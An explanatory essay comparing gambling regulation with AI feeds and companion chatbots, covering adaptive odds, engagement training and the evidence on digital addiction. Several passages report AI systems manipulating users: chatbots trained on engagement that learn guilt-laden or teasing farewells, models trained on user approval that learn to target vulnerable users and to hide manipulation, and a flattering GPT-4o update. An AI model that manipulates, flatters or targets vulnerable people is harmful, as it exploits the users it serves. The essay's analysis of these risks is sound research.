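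A developer may change a game's odds only after taking it offline, and must then tell players with a notice such as "new odds". A clause saying that the rules may change at any time isn't acceptable. Free demonstration versions must reflect the paid game's chances of winning, which stops an operator from attracting newcomers with a generous demo.

In Nevada, every possible outcome must be available at the start of each play. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Technology Division Technical Policies* (2012) explained that this was meant to give each player the same chance of getting any winning or losing combination. A game that let players earn a rank or status had to keep the same expected return at every level.

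Both regulators were concerned with fairness, and the British standard's stated aim is that games "operate fairly". A game with fixed odds can still be fast and absorbing, but the rules have the useful side effect of preventing a machine from using its odds to exploit information it gathers about a player. Designers can study thousands of gamblers to build a more gripping game, but that game then offers everyone the same odds.

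Adaptation also limits what slot machine research can predict about AI feeds, because nearly all of that research is on machines that don't adapt to the player. If an adaptive feed holds people longer than a fixed one would, experiments on fixed machines will underestimate its effect.

### Nevada's exception for choosing games

Nevada's regulations do allow one kind of adaptation. A machine may use an "identifier" to decide which games a player sees or can choose. An identifier is a verifiable fact about a player or group, such as how often they gamble, how much they spend, how skilled they are or which services they subscribe to. The rule doesn't require the games offered to different people to have the same return, but each game must meet the state's minimum.

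The Nevada Gaming Control Board requires a log entry whenever a system assigns an identifier. The entry must give the time, the player's number if known, the type of identifier and the reason for assigning it, such as wagering or social media activity. Operators must keep the log for at least 30 days, protect it from alteration and be able to export it in a readable form.

Nevada lets a casino personalise which games it offers a player, but not the odds within a game. That distinction is hard to apply to a feed, where the service is choosing the next video. It is even harder to apply when the feed generates content, because the same system can predict what a person wants and then make it.

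### What an equivalent rule could require

A regulator that wanted to carry the ban on adaptive odds over to feeds would have several options.

| Gambling rule | Possible rule for a feed | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Odds don't depend on earlier play | The feed ignores what the person has watched | It removes the personalisation that makes the feed useful |
| Expected return doesn't depend on a player's rank | The quality of the next item doesn't depend on how likely the person is to leave | The system's own predictions are the easiest measure of quality |
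| Odds change only while the game is offline | The model doesn't learn during a session | A model that has stopped learning can still react to what the person does |
| The operator logs the reason for an identifier | The company logs the reason for each item | A predicted score may not be a reason that anyone can understand |

The second option comes closest to forbidding the slot machine that pays out when a player starts to tire. An auditor could take a viewer's recorded history, change only the signs that the person was about to leave, such as faster swiping, and check whether the system chose a better video. But faster swiping can also mean that the viewer dislikes the current topic, and a feed that ignored the swiping would be worse for everyone. The rule is even harder to apply to a chatbot, which has to reply differently when someone says goodbye.

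Nevada's rules for games involving skill suggest a more flexible approach. When a player's skill affects the result, nobody can fix the payback exactly in advance, so the machine must calculate its actual payback every 10,000 games and stop if it differs from the theoretical figure by more than 4 per cent three times in a row. A regulator could set a similar range for something measurable in a feed, such as the proportion of generated episodes that end with their main question unanswered, and let the system adapt within it.

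### How training can produce a tactic nobody designed

An adaptive system can learn a harmful tactic that its developers never thought of. This could happen, for example, if a company trains a companion chatbot, which people talk to as a friend or partner, to keep conversations going.

1. The chatbot varies its replies. Because it learned to write from human text, it occasionally answers a goodbye with guilt ("You're leaving already?") or a teaser ("Before you go, there's something I never told you").
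2. The company records whether the person sends another message.
3. Training makes the replies that led to another message more likely.

The following numbers are invented. At first, 2 per cent of the chatbot's farewells contain a teaser and the rest are plain. People send another message after 15 per cent of teasers and 5 per cent of plain farewells. If each round of training changes the probability of a reply in proportion to its success, the ratio of teasers to plain farewells triples every round:

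ratio after n rounds = (2 / 98) × 3ⁿ

| Rounds of training | Farewells with a teaser |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 1 | 6% |
| 2 | 16% |
| 3 | 36% |
| 4 | 62% |
| 5 | 83% |

Real training methods use other formulas, and developers usually penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour, which would slow or stop the rise in teasers. But the process doesn't require anyone to want teasers or to know that the chatbot uses them, because it rewards a teaser and a good joke equally if both get another message.

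ByteDance's advertising system, which trains on clicks, follows the same process. Bu and colleagues also mention Meta's AdLlama, a language model that learned to write advertisements from past click rates. Meta's 2025 paper, *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, reports a ten-week test with nearly 35,000 advertisers and 640,000 versions of advertisements. AdLlama's advertisements had a click rate 6.7 per cent higher than those from a model trained to imitate selected advertisements.

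That is a substantial gain, but both clearer and more misleading wording can attract clicks. These two advertising systems are also poor at finding an individual's weaknesses. ByteDance pools each video's clicks across many viewers, so its system learns what works on people in general. A chatbot has much more information about each person, because what they write can reveal that they are lonely, grieving or easily flattered.

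### Chatbots trained on users' responses

Chai Research, a companion app company, ran an early test of engagement training in a chatbot. Robert Irvine and colleagues describe it in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023). They trained a scoring model on signals from users' behaviour. The chatbot then wrote several possible replies, and the scoring model filtered out those that seemed unlikely to keep the user engaged. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, this lengthened the average conversation by up to 70 per cent and raised retention by more than 30 per cent.

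These gains are far larger than the fractions of a per cent that Kuaishou gets from improving its recommenders. One likely reason is that Chai started from GPT-J, a small language model that was weak even for 2023, while Kuaishou had already refined its system many times. The result shows that selecting replies for engagement can work very well, but it isn't evidence of manipulation, because people also talk for longer when the conversation is better.

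In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues tested whether language models learn to manipulate users when trained on their approval. Another language model simulated the users. The trained models reliably learned manipulative or deceptive ways to win approval. When only 2 per cent of the simulated users were vulnerable to this, the models learned to recognise and target those users while behaving well with everyone else.

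A hypothetical example shows why a small minority can be enough. Suppose a manipulative reply gains 1 point of approval from a vulnerable user and loses half a point from anyone else.

| Who receives manipulative replies | Average change in approval per user |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.02 × 1 − 0.98 × 0.5 = −0.47 |
| Only vulnerable users | 0.02 × 1 = +0.02 |
| Nobody | 0 |

A system that had to treat everyone alike would learn not to manipulate, but one that can tell users apart does best by manipulating only the people who are susceptible to it. A slot machine must give every player the same odds, an important protection that gambling law provides almost by accident.

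Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the problem with further safety training and with AI judges that filtered out bad replies. Both helped in some settings but backfired in others, and the manipulation sometimes became subtler. The study's main weakness is that the researchers decided in advance that some simulated users would reward manipulation. It shows that a model can learn to find vulnerable users through training if they exist, but not how many real people would respond this way.

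A milder version of the problem soon appeared with real users. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model had become too flattering. The company later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It said this and other changes had weakened the reward that had kept flattery in check. The added reward measured approval rather than time spent, and the model's tone changed in general instead of being tailored to each user.

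### Companion apps that resist goodbyes

Some commercial chatbots already use the tactics in the farewell example. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (Julian De Freitas and colleagues, 2025) examined how six popular companion apps responded to 1,200 goodbyes. Five of them sometimes applied emotional pressure, for instance by making the person feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss.

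The team then reproduced these replies in controlled conversations. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, manipulative farewells increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The experiments are better evidence about generated content than most slot machine research because they varied the reply itself and measured whether people stayed, with no money at stake.

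The study doesn't show where the apps' behaviour came from. A company could have written the tactic into its instructions, or training on engagement could have strengthened it. The model could also have learned it from fiction, where characters often beg each other to stay. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing the same chatbot's farewells before and after engagement training.

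In the experiments, manipulative farewells also made people more likely to say they would stop using the app, especially when the chatbot sounded needy or coercive. A system that learns only from the next few minutes of use would not detect this effect, but one that learns from whether people are still using the app after six months might drop the tactic.

### Rewards over longer periods

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that training systems on long-term results instead creates a different risk. An algorithm that maximises clicks over time can do so by changing people's preferences so that their clicks become easier to predict.

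A short-sighted system takes the user's tastes as they are and picks whatever gets the most engagement now. In simplified notation, it chooses the item a that maximises r(s, a), where r is the immediate reward and s is the user's current state, including their tastes. A system trained over a longer period maximises a sum:

r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … + r(sₙ, aₙ)

Each state depends partly on what the system showed before. The system can therefore do better overall by showing something less rewarding today if that makes the person more responsive tomorrow.

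Suppose a viewer enjoys cooking videos and watches them for 10 minutes a day. The system could instead show an endless serial, which the viewer watches for only 6 minutes a day at first. After ten days, the viewer is attached to the characters and watches for 20 minutes a day. These numbers are invented too.

| Period over which the system is rewarded | Cooking videos | Serial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 10 minutes | 6 minutes |
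| 7 days | 70 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 14 days | 140 minutes | 140 minutes |
| 30 days | 300 minutes | 460 minutes |

A system rewarded over a week would choose the cooking videos, and one rewarded over a month would choose the serial. The second system needs only enough records to learn that people who see the early episodes watch more later, and it can learn this without any concept of a preference.

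Current feeds may not behave like this. Kuaishou's published formula, for example, scores each video separately. Learning from delayed effects is also difficult, because hundreds of other videos and everything else in the viewer's life come between the first episode and the result. Even if feeds do change people's tastes, the change need not be harmful. A music service that gradually introduced someone to opera would change their preferences, and many people would be grateful.

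A short-sighted system can still change people's tastes, but only as a side effect for which it gets no reward. For example, the recommender simulated by Bolis and colleagues drew users into overuse even though it could not plan to change them. Simulated users who relied more on planning did better than those who acted from habit, but hiding the healthy alternative led more users of both kinds into overuse. This is a reason to look at what people know about their alternatives as well as how far ahead the recommender plans.

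In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Micah Carroll and colleagues tested a possible remedy, also in simulation. They trained a model to predict how a recommender would change users' tastes, then penalised recommenders for shifting those tastes outside a range considered safe. These recommenders avoided manipulation and still generated engagement. Deciding what counts as safe is difficult, because someone has to distinguish a person who loves opera from one who can't stop watching a serial.

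### How a gambling company chose whom to send offers

Gambling companies can adapt to individuals without touching the odds, by changing the offers they send. The expected profit from an offer is:

extra stakes × house edge − cost of the bonus

With a house edge of 10 per cent, a $20 bonus that leads one customer to stake an extra $100 loses the company $10 on average. If it leads another customer to stake an extra $1,000, the company makes $80 on average. A model that predicts how much extra each customer will stake will direct bonuses towards the second customer. People who find it hard to stop once they have started are likely to be targeted, even if the model has no information about who has a gambling problem.

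On 19 September 2026, The New York Times reported that DraftKings, an American sports betting and online casino company, had built a model of this kind. The report, summarised in Landymore's *DraftKings Is Using AI to Identify Problem Gamblers and Get Them Hooked* (2026), drew on documents and numerous former employees, including some who had helped build the model. DraftKings began work on it in mid-2023. The model used information such as how often people gambled and their daily account balances, and gave higher scores to those likely to lose more money for each promotion they received.

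Jayden Butts, a former data analyst who tested the model, told the Times that the company was looking for traits that indicated "a good investment", and that by this logic the best investment would be a problem gambler. Another former analyst described the approach as "If you lose more, we give you more, so you keep playing more." Defector's *The Gambling Companies Need Their Customers' Misery* (2026) also notes that former employees spoke on the record, which makes their testimony stronger than anonymous claims.

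This evidence does not fully support Landymore's headline. The model reportedly predicted losses, and Butts made the connection to problem gambling. No published figures show how many people with high scores had gambling problems, or how much more anyone lost because of the offers.

In *NYT*, a summary of the investigation for the trade publication iGaming Times, Tupikova (2026) reports that the model ranked online casino players and that DraftKings shelved a separate model of harm. Both models could have used the same kinds of data. A strict ban on adapting to individuals would therefore also stop a company from sending fewer offers to someone who showed signs of trouble. Some regulators require operators to look for such signs.

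DraftKings told three Democratic lawmakers that it doesn't target customers who are likely to lose, which is the central accusation against it (Tupikova, 2026, *DraftKings Tells Congress It Does Not Target Losing Bettors*). But it withheld figures on losses and revenue, which could have helped outsiders check the denial.

The Massachusetts Gaming Commission has told its staff to question DraftKings and to survey how licensed sportsbooks use AI (Tupikova, 2026, *Massachusetts to Review How Sportsbooks Use AI After the DraftKings Report*). Law360's *DraftKings Uses AI To Exploit Losing Bettors, Suit Alleges* reports a proposed class action in Massachusetts federal court. The suit's claims are allegations, and some may simply repeat the Times's reporting.

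If the former employees are right, the case shows that a company can personalise the parts of a product that the rules don't cover. It can leave a casino game's certified odds unchanged while varying who receives a bonus, when and how often. Similarly, if a rule covered only a feed's videos, a company might personalise its notifications instead.

### Unknown tactics and the most responsive users

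Nevada's regulators could stop Universal from adding near misses because they could identify the program that produced them. A tactic that a feed learns may have no separate program. It may also be too new to have a name, so it won't appear on any list of banned features.

Such lists are still worthwhile, because manipulative farewells are easy to recognise and an inspector can test for them by saying goodbye to a chatbot a few hundred times. But if a company bans appeals to guilt and still rewards extra messages in training, the chatbot could learn to use teasers instead. If the company bans teasers too, the chatbot might learn to raise a fascinating subject whenever a conversation seems to be ending.

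A company could also exclude everything after a goodbye from its training data, so that the system earns no reward for delaying a departure. It would have to exclude those minutes from total session length too, or the system would still be rewarded for them. This wouldn't cover tactics that work before the person says goodbye, so the company would still need to check for unexpected changes in behaviour after each round of training.

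It would also need to look beyond averages. If a new version adds an hour a day for 2 per cent of users and changes nothing for the rest, the average rises by only 1.2 minutes, which looks like a modest improvement. A system trained on total time is rewarded equally for this result and for adding 1.2 minutes a day for every user.

To find those users, a company would have to release the new version to a random half of its users and compare how much the heaviest 2 per cent of viewers watch in each half, since many heavy viewers may always have watched that much. If the gap were large, the company could follow both groups for a month and measure their sleep, their spending and whether they had tried to cut down.

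## Losing money, losing time and the question of addiction

A gambler can lose sleep and friends, but the main loss is money, which is easy to count. *Facing up to Problem Gambling* quotes the writer Drew Rooke, according to whom an Australian machine played at its maximum stake and speed can take $600 to $1,200 an hour. The expected loss grows with every play, and gamblers can lose money they don't have. In a survey by the polling company Roy Morgan (2025), 3.6 per cent of respondents said gambling had caused financial problems for them or their household, and 3.4 per cent had borrowed money or sold something to gamble.

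A viewer can lose at most 24 hours in a day. Someone who stops scrolling tonight has a full day tomorrow, whereas a gambler who stops tonight may spend years repaying a loan. A feed does lasting damage less directly, for example when a student loses so much sleep that they fail their exams, or when someone lets a friendship lapse because they spend every evening with a chatbot.

Lost time is also harder to value than lost money. A gambler may think an evening's play was worth $50, but would still rather have played for free. Time spent on a feed may be a waste or a welcome rest. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) cites research by Reinecke and Hofmann in which more than half of social media sessions conflicted with another important goal. But a tired person may be right to watch videos instead of cleaning the kitchen.

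Feeds can cost users money too. Kuaishou's advertising system receives a higher reward when viewers buy something, and many companion apps charge a subscription. But neither makes users pay for each video or reply, so the cost doesn't automatically rise with use.

### Applying the criteria for gambling disorder

The DSM-5's nine criteria for gambling disorder show how far the comparison with feeds and chatbots can go.

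| Criterion for gambling disorder | Closest equivalent for a feed or chatbot |
|---|---|
| Needing to bet more for the same excitement | Needing longer sessions for the same effect |
| Restlessness or irritability when cutting down | The same feelings without the app |
| Repeated failed attempts to cut down or stop | The same |
| Preoccupation with gambling | Thinking about the app or chatbot for much of the day |
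| Gambling when distressed | Scrolling or chatting to escape distress |
| Returning another day to win back losses | None |
| Lying about how much one gambles | Hiding how much one uses the app |
| Risking or losing a relationship, job or education | The same |
| Relying on others for money after gambling losses | None |

Some of these equivalents are less exact than they seem. Longer sessions may just mean that someone has more free time. Someone who talks to a chatbot when distressed may be avoiding a problem, or sensibly seeking advice about it.

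Withdrawal is easier to recognise. Esther Rincón, a psychologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its “addictive” nature* (2025), gives the example of someone who scrolls in bed every night. She sees no problem with the habit itself, but would be concerned if the person felt restless or irritable on a night without it.

Chasing losses has no real equivalent in AI feeds. A gambler who is $300 down could recover it with one lucky spin, so the loss is a reason to keep playing. With a 10 per cent house edge, staking another $1,000 costs $100 on average, which leaves even more to win back. Nobody can win back an evening spent scrolling. A viewer might finish a disappointing serial because they have already watched ten hours of it, but watching the rest won't bring those hours back.

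Removing the two criteria about money leaves seven, and it isn't obvious how many of those a person should have to meet. Many people meet milder versions of them. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song report in *Digital addiction* (2026) that 84 per cent of the American smartphone users surveyed often or always experienced at least one sign of moderate addiction, and 41 per cent at least one sign of severe addiction. A checklist that flags so many people can't by itself distinguish a disorder from ordinary heavy use.

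Both main diagnostic manuals include gambling disorder, but neither recognises a disorder of social media or chatbot use. Eken, Solak and colleagues (2026), in *Management of Behavioral Addictions via Artificial Intelligence based Digital Technologies*, note that gaming disorder is in the ICD-11, but the DSM lists it only as a condition for further study. Researchers also study excessive use of social media and smartphones, but without official criteria they rely on questionnaires, many of them adapted from questionnaires for other addictions.

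### How much use people would rather avoid

Economists can study loss of control without a diagnosis. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) defines addiction as a combination of habit formation, in which using an app today increases the desire to use it later, and a self-control problem, in which people use the app more than they would have chosen in advance.

In 2020 the researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults and recorded their phone use for about 15 weeks. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They tested two treatments, each assigned at random.

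The first treatment paid people $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. They still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. If the money alone had mattered, the difference would have disappeared when the payments stopped, so its slow decline is evidence of habit formation.

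The second treatment let people set a daily time limit for each app, starting the next day. Most of them couldn't immediately override it. Nobody was required or paid to set a limit, but 78 per cent set limits that restricted their use and kept them until the final weeks. Use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent. On average, people gave up $4.20 to keep this feature for three weeks, which they would have had little reason to do if they expected to follow their own plans without it.

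To estimate the long-term effect of self-control problems, the researchers combined these results in a mathematical model. An extra minute today strengthens the habit, which leads to more use later. In simplified form, if each minute of use creates demand for another h minutes, an initial 22 minutes becomes:

22 + 22h + 22h² + … = 22 / (1 − h)

If h is about 0.54, the total is 48 minutes a day. The more complicated full model also gives 48 minutes, or 31 per cent of all use. This is the basis for the claim that self-control problems cause almost a third of social media use.

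The experiment directly showed a reduction of 16 per cent. The 31 per cent figure also depends on assumptions about how habits build up and fade. It may be too low, because most alternative assumptions gave a larger effect, as did adjusting the sample to resemble the American population. But the surveys guided people through setting limits that matched their ideal use, and the researchers suspect that just offering the feature would have had a smaller effect.

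Allcott and colleagues (2026) have since estimated that the unwanted use costs people $4.62 each over three weeks. With 48 minutes of extra use a day, that is less than 30 cents per extra hour. The figure is low partly because people still get something out of the extra time. It doesn't include effects on others, such as friends who use an app more because someone else does.

The loss comes to about $20.3 billion a year across the United States. Estimates of the value of a single platform to its American users range from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year. So people can use social media more than they want to and still be better off with it.

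### What happens when people leave

If feeds do serious harm, people should feel better after leaving them. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on this, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers offered a random 27 per cent of users $150 to stay off their platform for the six weeks before the 2020 American election. The others received $25 to stay off for only the first week.

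People who left Facebook for the longer period scored 0.060 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety. That would move a typical user from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The gain from leaving Instagram was smaller, at 0.041, and was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes tested. For comparison, psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve well-being by an average of 0.27 standard deviations.

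People spent most of the time they saved on other apps. Those who left Facebook used it 37 minutes less a day, but their total app use fell by only 9 minutes. Those who left Instagram spent about as long on their phones as before. The experiment therefore mostly compared Facebook and Instagram with other apps, so it can't show how people would feel if they replaced scrolling with sleep or exercise.

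Heavier users didn't benefit significantly more than lighter ones. This is a problem for the comparison with gambling, where losses mount with every play. The effect was larger for women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram, at 0.111 standard deviations, but the researchers hadn't planned that comparison.

Quitting a platform alone may also feel different from quitting along with everyone else. In their 2026 account, Allcott and colleagues cite research by Leonardo Bursztyn's team showing that some people stay on a platform they would prefer didn't exist because they fear missing out while others use it. An experiment that removes one person at a time can't measure what those people would gain if the platform disappeared for everyone.

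### A trial of chatbot use

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, engaging voice. Within each group, some people discussed personal topics, some impersonal ones, and others could talk about anything.

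People who used the chatbot longer each day ended the trial lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. However, the researchers didn't assign anyone to use it for longer, so people who became lonelier during the four weeks might have turned to the chatbot as a result. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it couldn't show whether people would have been better off without one.

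Random assignment does show that design affected how long people talked. People assigned the engaging voice averaged 6.16 minutes a day, 42 per cent more than the 4.35 minutes averaged by those assigned text. But when Fang and colleagues compared people with the same usage time, users of either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than users of text. These advantages faded among people who talked for longer.

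That comparison needs care because the voices changed how long people talked, so people with equal times in the two groups may have differed in other ways. For example, someone who used text for 10 minutes a day may have been especially keen, while 10 minutes was less unusual with the engaging voice.

The trial also provides little evidence about people who talk to a companion chatbot for hours. The average participant spent 5.32 minutes a day, barely more than the researchers had asked for, and even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes.

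None of these experiments tested a feed of AI-generated videos, and the two on social media took place in 2020, before short videos became so common. For future research, Allcott and colleagues suggest distinguishing entertaining features, which could make people want to allow themselves more time in future, from addictive ones, which would make them want to restrict it.

Researchers could use that distinction to test generated videos by adding them to the feeds of a random half of users, then letting everyone set limits for the following week. If the users who were shown generated videos watched more and set looser limits, the videos would probably have improved the feed. If they watched more but set tighter limits, or paid more for the ability to set them, the videos would have made self-control harder.

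### The case against calling it addiction

Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood, whose earlier research found that likes have little effect on habitual posters, argue that most heavy social media users have a habit rather than an addiction. Nature Asia's *Instagram users overestimate social media addiction* (2025) describes their survey of 380 American Instagram users, in which 18 per cent at least somewhat agreed that they were addicted but only 2 per cent had symptoms that suggested a risk of addiction.

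They suspect that the news media contribute to this gap. In three years of American news coverage, they found 4,383 articles that mentioned "social media addiction" and 50 that mentioned "social media habit". The label itself may also do harm. In an experiment with 824 other users, those prompted to think of their use as an addiction felt less in control of it and blamed both themselves and Instagram more.

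Experiments on motivation also cast doubt on the addiction label. According to one theory of drug addiction, users come to want a drug more and more without enjoying it more. Gunschera and colleagues compared 122 people who said they felt addicted to TikTok with 113 who said they didn't. The first group was no more willing to work for time on the app, although the statistical evidence for this was weak. They also enjoyed TikTok more than the others did, which the theory doesn't predict. The researchers warn that treatments designed for drug addiction, such as abstinence, may not suit these people, and that questionnaires based on its symptoms can make ordinary behaviour look like an illness.

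The same dispute has reached the courts. Techdirt's *The ‘Social Media Addiction’ Narrative May Be More Harmful Than Social Media* describes lawsuits by about 1,600 plaintiffs against Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube. The plaintiffs' lawyers compare social media to cigarettes, but Techdirt objects that social media addiction isn't a recognised clinical condition. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google negligent in the first case to reach trial. That verdict doesn't settle the medical question, because a company can be negligent without causing a recognised addiction.

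The sceptics are right that feeling addicted is poor evidence of addiction. But the 2 per cent figure is uncertain because it is only about eight of the 380 people surveyed. Their average age was 44, and Natalia Martín-María, another psychologist quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, recommends repeating the study with people aged 12 to 30. Even 2 per cent would be higher than the World Health Organization's figure of 1.2 per cent for gambling disorder, although questionnaire answers that suggest a risk of addiction are much weaker evidence than a diagnosis.

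Rincón says that clinicians do see very serious cases, including children who are failing at school. Her patients rarely come in because they feel addicted to Instagram. More often they come in with another problem, such as anxiety, depression or a substance addiction, and the overuse emerges later. The overuse may be a symptom of the other problem or may be making it worse. Gunschera and colleagues also accept that people's distress is real, and note that scores on addiction questionnaires predict poor mental health better than time spent does.

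Heavy use can be harmful even if it is only a habit. Habit formation is half of the definition of addiction used in the *Digital Addiction* experiment, and someone who scrolls for 48 minutes longer than they wanted to loses that time whichever label applies. The label matters most for treatment, because a person with a bad habit may only need to turn off notifications. It matters less to a regulator deciding whether to restrict a design, who can ask whether the design makes people use a product more than they would choose to.

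### Who accounts for the losses

Harm from slot machines is highly concentrated. The Victorian Government's *Losses by gambling product and risk status* (2025) reports that people who met the criteria for problem gambling accounted for two-thirds of the $3.4 billion lost on gaming machines in the Australian state in 2022–23. For comparison, Roy Morgan classed 2.9 per cent of Australian adults as problem gamblers in 2024–25.

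NHPR's *Most casino revenue in Massachusetts comes from problem gamblers* (2024) reports that researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst attributed 90 per cent of casino revenue to problem or at-risk gamblers. This figure is even higher, but it isn't directly comparable because it includes people at risk and isn't limited to slot machines.

This is hard to measure precisely. *Concentration of gambling spending by product type* explains that surveys probably miss many heavy gamblers, who also tend to underestimate their losses. Companies' account records show exactly what people spent, but *The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers* notes that these records don't clearly identify who has a gambling problem.

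A few customers can account for much of a product's revenue without being harmed by it. In one study described in *Gambling consumption and harm*, the 4.2 per cent of gamblers who spent the most accounted for half of all spending, but only 29 per cent of these big spenders had a gambling problem. A spending cap that affected only this group would mostly restrict people without a gambling problem. It would also miss the 54 per cent of people with gambling problems who weren't among the biggest spenders.

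Unwanted social media use seems to be more widely spread. In the *Digital Addiction* model, self-control problems added more than 100 minutes a day for 13 per cent of people and more than 60 minutes for 32 per cent, a group that includes the first. They added less than 10 minutes for 22 per cent. Since the average was 48 minutes, these figures imply a minimum share for the people most affected:

- The top 13 per cent accounted for at least 0.13 × 100 = 13 of the 48 minutes, or 27 per cent of unwanted use.
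- The top 32 per cent accounted for at least 13 + 0.19 × 60 = 24.4 minutes, or 51 per cent.

The true shares are higher, because many people were well above these thresholds. The problem affects a much larger share of the population than problem gambling does.

The available figures for chatbots measure emotional use, not time spent. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used software to search more than 3 million conversations for emotional content and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of it. Very heavy use was associated with signs of emotional dependence, but many people use ChatGPT heavily for work.

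Given these patterns, a rule that halved problem gamblers' losses on Victoria's machines would cut revenue by a third, or about $1.1 billion a year, even if nobody else changed their behaviour. Gambling companies would bear most of that cost, along with any government that taxes them, while most players would hardly notice. If a rule costs the industry almost nothing, it probably hasn't helped many of the people it was meant to protect.

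A feed that stopped exploiting self-control problems could also lose a lot of business, since these problems account for almost a third of use in the model. But the lost viewing would come from a much larger share of its users. A strict limit for everyone would inconvenience the 22 per cent who have little or no problem, while a limit on only the heaviest viewers would miss much of the unwanted use. Allcott and colleagues therefore favour tools that let people choose how much help they need. A time limit on chatbots would be even harder to target, because it would treat a programmer who uses one all day at work the same as a lonely person who can't stop talking to one at night.

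## Limits on the product: speed, stakes and features

Limits on a slot machine's speed and stakes reduce the expected loss per hour, which is stake × house edge × plays per hour.

Britain now limits online slots to a £5 stake and one spin every 2.5 seconds. At those limits, a player can make 1,440 spins an hour. If the house edge is 5 per cent, each spin costs 25p on average, so the expected loss is £360 an hour. The table shows the effect of changing one factor at a time.

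| Change | Stake | House edge | Spins per hour | Expected loss per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | £5 | 5% | 1,440 | £360 |
| Lower stake | £2 | 5% | 1,440 | £144 |
| One spin every 5 seconds | £5 | 5% | 720 | £180 |
| Higher house edge | £5 | 10% | 1,440 | £720 |

Because the factors multiply, halving any one of them halves the loss. Britain limits the stake and the speed but sets no minimum payout, so a company could double its edge, and the player's losses, without breaking either limit.

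Few people play near the maximum. According to the Gambling Commission's *Market overview* (2026), the average session on a British online slot in early 2026 lasted 15 minutes and cost the player £3.82, or about £15 an hour. The limits mainly restrain the few people who would otherwise bet a lot very quickly.

The formula also leaves out how people react to a limit. Someone who plays half as fast for twice as long loses just as much. DCMS, the British government department responsible for gambling, notes in *Online Slots Stake Limit* (2023) that a stake limit could fail if people play faster or for longer, or move to other products or unlicensed sites.

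### Britain's 2021 rules for online slots

In October 2021, the Gambling Commission set a minimum of 2.5 seconds per spin. It banned autoplay, which keeps a game spinning by itself, and "slam stops", which let players cut a spin short. It also banned split screens showing several slots at once, and celebrations of losses disguised as wins. Games had to display how much time and money the player had spent in the session.

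The Gambling Commission's 2023 *Assessment of online games design changes* compared the six months before the rules with the six months after, using data from a sample of gambling companies.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per month | 32.6 million | 39.2 million |
| Sessions longer than an hour | 7.8% | 6.9% |
| Accounts losing more than £50 a month | 26.7% | 26.6% |
| Accounts losing more than £200 a month | 10.3% | 10.0% |
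| Accounts losing more than £1,000 a month | 1.9% | 1.7% |
| Spins with a stake above £2 | 3.9% | 3.3% |

People did not make up for slower spins by betting more on each one. Bets above £100 fell by more than half. DCMS also reports that the share of recent slot players who said they at least sometimes spent more than they could afford fell from 56 to 48 per cent.

The share of long sessions fell, but this is less impressive than it looks. People played a fifth more sessions overall, so the number of long ones still rose by about 6.1 per cent. The sample gained about 6.6 million sessions a month, but only about 155,000 more long ones. If most of the extra sessions came from casual players, the share could have fallen without anyone cutting a long session short.

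The Gambling Commission also found no significant change in players' ability to keep to the time they had intended to play, a result that matters more for feeds. Players did not report being more aware of their time and spending either, although most already said they were aware of both. The rules may have made play a little less intense, but there is no sign that they gave people more control over how long they played.

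A before-and-after comparison like this can't separate the effect of a rule from the effects of anything else that changed at the same time. The Gambling Commission acknowledges several such changes. Many companies had adopted similar rules voluntarily in 2020, so some people in the "before" group were already playing the modified games, which would hide part of the effect. But some companies introduced their own stake limits, which could make the rules look more effective than they were. Covid restrictions changed, and companies were contacting more customers who showed signs of harm. The two periods also fell in different halves of the year.

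The surveys asked about the previous 12 months, so some people interviewed after October 2021 may have been describing how they played before the rules took effect. The samples also included too few people with gambling problems to study them properly.

A comparison with other online casino games, such as roulette, would have helped, because they did not get similar rules until 17 January 2025, according to the law firm Wiggin's *Remote game design changes*. If long sessions had become rarer on slots but not on roulette, the rules would be a more likely explanation. The Gambling Commission did check whether players had switched to other products, and found no sizeable shift.

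The industry's figures suggest a larger effect, but they are hard to interpret. DCMS reports that after most companies adopted the voluntary rules, the average time between spins rose from 6.3 to 7.1 seconds and the average loss per player fell by 35 per cent, from 51p to 33p. The slower pace would reduce spins per hour by only 11 per cent, so most of the fall in losses must have come from something else, such as shorter sessions, smaller bets or ordinary variation in payouts.

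### The 2025 stake caps

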